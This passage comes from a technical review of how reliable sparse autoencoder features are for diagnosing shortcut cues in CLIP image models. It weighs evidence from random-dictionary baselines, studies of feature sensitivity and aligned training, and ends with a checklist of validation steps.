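Li's figures are not a direct estimate for the diagnosis of Dreyer and colleagues. Li used an L1 penalty, trained on only 4,000 images, and edited every token in a layer before the last. Li's test also compares changes in the whole output rather than in the score for one prompt. Suppose removing a feature changes the output by a vector of length 1, with only 0.1 of that along the text embedding. A matched feature passes the test even if its effect differs by a vector of length 0.5. If that difference lies along the text embedding, removing the matched feature could change the score in the opposite direction. A pair can also fail because of differences that don't affect the prompt's score. For a diagnosis,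 a better test would directly compare how much the score falls when each feature is removed.

### Would a random dictionary do as well?

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, question whether a feature must be a real part of a model if people can interpret it and use it to change the model's output. They test SAEs that were partly prevented from learning. In one version, the feature directions stay random and only the encoder learns. In another, the encoder rows stay random. In the "soft-frozen" version, each feature direction can move, but its cosine with its random starting direction must remain at least 0.8.

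The table shows results for one kind of SAE on the language model Gemma 2 2B. "Finding a concept" means predicting a property of a text, such as its topic, from one feature, where guessing scores 0.50. "Editing a fact" means changing one attribute of a city, such as its country, without changing the others.

| | Fully trained | Soft-frozen directions | Random directions | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
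| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Finding a concept | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing a fact | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs on the standard tests. This is nearly right for finding concepts, because almost any concept will fit some of the 73,728 features by chance.

For editing, the conclusion depends on the soft-frozen SAE, whose directions are less random than the name suggests. If a direction must keep a cosine of 0.8 with its starting point, training can still give it a cosine of 0.6 with any direction perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in this model typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so a soft-frozen SAE can learn a great deal. The editing score was much lower with fully random directions, but it was still 0.68 with a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a cosine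 of at most 0.31 with a perpendicular direction.

In a separate experiment, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, a top-k SAE recovered 43% of them, and three other kinds of SAE recovered only 7% to 9%. All four explained about 71% of the variance, and they recovered almost exclusively the most common features. This supports the earlier worry that a shortcut that is rare in the SAE's training images may get no feature, although the artificial features were independent of each other, whereas ducks and water tend to appear together.

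The evidence on CLIP itself is limited. Korznikov and colleagues compared the images that activate trained SAE features in a ViT-B/32 with the images that activate features of an SAE with random weights. Some trained features in layers 3 and 9 were clearer, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. They showed examples but did not count them or ask independent judges to rate them. Klotz and colleagues' edited photographs are better evidence that trained SAEs on CLIP beat random ones.

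A plausible name and a successful removal are weak evidence for a diagnosis when a researcher has picked the feature from thousands of candidates. If a random dictionary produces as many convincing "shortcuts" under the same review, the features flagged in the SAE don't show that it has found anything.

### Features that stay silent

A water feature can be inactive on some images that contain water, and looking only at the images where it is active won't reveal these misses. Its contribution score on the missed images is zero, so the diagnosis wrongly suggests that water played no role.

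In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how common this is in Gemma 2 2B. They gave a language model 15 texts that activate a feature and asked it to write ten similar ones. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts that activate it. Of 1,347 features that scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. Poor imitation by the language model does not explain these low scores, since people rated 79% of the new texts that failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from the originals, close to the 83% for real activating texts.

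About 6% of the clearest features miss at least half of the cases they should detect. The true rate may be higher, because the researchers excluded rare features and those that needed a long context, which left only about a fifth of their sample. Average sensitivity also fell as dictionaries grew, in all seven kinds of SAE they tested. Absorption is a known cause of low sensitivity. For example, a feature for mathematics may not activate on texts about algebra because a more specific algebra feature is active.

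A top-k SAE can also leave a feature inactive because other features are slightly stronger. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, tested this on GPT-2 by rewording texts without changing their meaning and measuring whether the same features stayed active (sensitivity). They varied the dictionary size and *k*, the number of features allowed to be active, independently. For rare features (those active in 0.5% to 5% of cases), average sensitivity fell from 0.645 at *k* = 32 to 0.591 at 64 and 0.497 at 128. Dictionary size made almost no difference, with averages between 0.570 and 0.589.

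Allowing more features (a larger *k*) makes each one less reliable, because scores near the cutoff are then closer together and a small change in wording can reorder them. Features just above the cutoff disappeared after rewording 94.1% of the time, compared with 0.6% for those furthest above it. Reconstruction improved as *k* grew, so choosing *k* by reconstruction quality alone makes this problem worse.

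Huang and colleagues found the same link to the cutoff when they checked two other language models, but they did not test images. A small crop or a change in brightness might have the same effect on CLIP as a change in wording has on a language model. Most features in the main SAE of Dreyer and colleagues are even rarer than those Huang and colleagues call "rare". At most 64 of its 17,455 usable features can be active for each image, so the average feature is active in at most 0.37% of images.

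The features nearest the cutoff are the weakest active ones, so they usually contribute little, and a shortcut that dominates a prediction is unlikely to fall below it. The greater risk is losing a faint cue that closely matches the prompt, because the SAE selects features by activation rather than by their effect on the score.

### More stable training, and whether stability is necessary

Several methods try to make SAEs more consistent. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, start from the observation that a feature's encoder row and its direction can become almost unrelated in ordinary training. Aligned training fixes their dot product at 1 for every feature:

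$$w_i^{\text{enc}} \cdot v_i = 1$$

In the language models Pythia 160M and Gemma 2 2B, this made SAEs from different seeds more similar, improved reconstruction, and left almost no features permanently inactive.

Aligned training had mixed results for removing shortcuts. In one test, a classifier had learned to use gender as a cue for profession, and the researchers removed the features that represented gender. On Pythia, aligned SAEs did better at every sparsity level. On Gemma, ordinary SAEs did slightly better when about 110 features or fewer were active, a range that includes the 64 used by Dreyer and colleagues. Aligned training looks promising for CLIP, but it still needs to be tested there.

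Stability can also be misleading. Brzozowski and Chung report that archetypal SAEs, another method meant to be stable, agreed across seeds only because every run started from the same clusters of data. Huang and colleagues addressed the cutoff instead of the seed. They trained features to keep their rank when a text is reworded, which raised the sensitivity of rare features by 8.8 points.

Another reply is that a diagnosis doesn't require a unique dictionary. Paulo and Belrose recommend treating an SAE's features as a useful way to divide up a model's representation, not a complete list of what the model uses. Leask and colleagues similarly suggest trying several dictionary sizes and choosing whichever suits the task. On this view, if removing a water feature lowers the score as predicted, it doesn't matter whether another SAE would split water into ten features.

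This is a good defence of a positive finding. If adding water to photographs raises the score for "waterbird", the shortcut exists, however the researcher came to suspect it. But the defence doesn't cover claims that CLIP has no shortcut for a class, that water is the *largest* influence, or that one model has more shortcuts than another, because these depend on how the dictionary divides the cues. It also requires a prediction that could have failed. Removing a feature selected for its large contribution will almost always lower the score, so the prediction should be about new images, preferably edited ones.

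### Cues that nobody can see

All of this assumes that a person can recognise the cue in a feature's top images. In *Invisible Shortcuts*, Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) studied the traces that cameras and image processing leave in the pixels, which people usually can't recognise by looking. For instance, photographs of football tend to be taken at longer focal lengths than photographs of plots of land, and different cameras and compression settings leave different patterns. A network can use these patterns to guess the subject.

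The researchers trained models with CLIP's training task on three sets of 6.4 million captioned web images. They selected the images so that the link between camera settings and topic was weaker than usual, natural or stronger than usual (0.166, 0.255 and 0.396 on a scale from 0 to 1). They then tested each model on matching a photograph from one type of camera, such as a smartphone, to a photograph from another type. They compared its success when the wrong candidates came from the same type of camera as the original and when they came from a different type. The stronger the link in the training data, the more the camera affected the result.

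This is good evidence that CLIP-style training can produce such shortcuts, because the researchers changed the suspected cause directly. The main results are for models with a ResNet-50 encoder trained on far fewer images than most CLIP models, so the size of the effect may differ in other models. The released CLIP and SigLIP models they examined were also sensitive to these traces, and adding a linear layer trained to hide compression settings reduced that sensitivity.

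Stojnić and colleagues did not use SAEs, so it is unknown whether camera traces get their own features. If they do, a person will see no connection among the feature's top images, and may dismiss it as uninterpretable or name it after whatever subject that camera often photographed. If they don't, the traces will be in the error term or mixed into other features. Linear classifiers trained on data from several sources are particularly at risk of relying on these traces. A feature for one clinic's camera could predict the diagnosis, like redness in the skin images, but looking at the lesions would not reveal it.

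### Checks before trusting a diagnosis

These results suggest several checks, most of which take little compute at CLIP's last layer because a researcher can calculate the class tokens once and reuse them for every SAE.

1. Train at least three SAEs with different seeds. For each flagged feature, find its match in the other SAEs and compare how much each removal lowers the score for the same prompt and images. Report the number of SAEs in which the finding recurs.
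2. Repeat the analysis with a smaller and a larger dictionary. Remove groups of related features together, such as all those for kinds of water, and compare the total effect between SAEs.
3. Run the same rules and the same manual review on an SAE with random directions, without telling the reviewers which SAE the flags came from.
4. Look for silence as well as activity. Add the suspected cue to photographs that lack it, and check whether the feature switches on. In a top-k SAE, also inspect the features just below the cutoff.
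5. Save the same photographs with different compression settings and sizes, and see which features and scores change. If the dataset records the camera or the clinic, compare images of the same class across sources.
6. Change the cue in the image and score it with CLIP alone. If the score doesn't change as predicted across many images, agreement between five SAEs is not enough to save the diagnosis.
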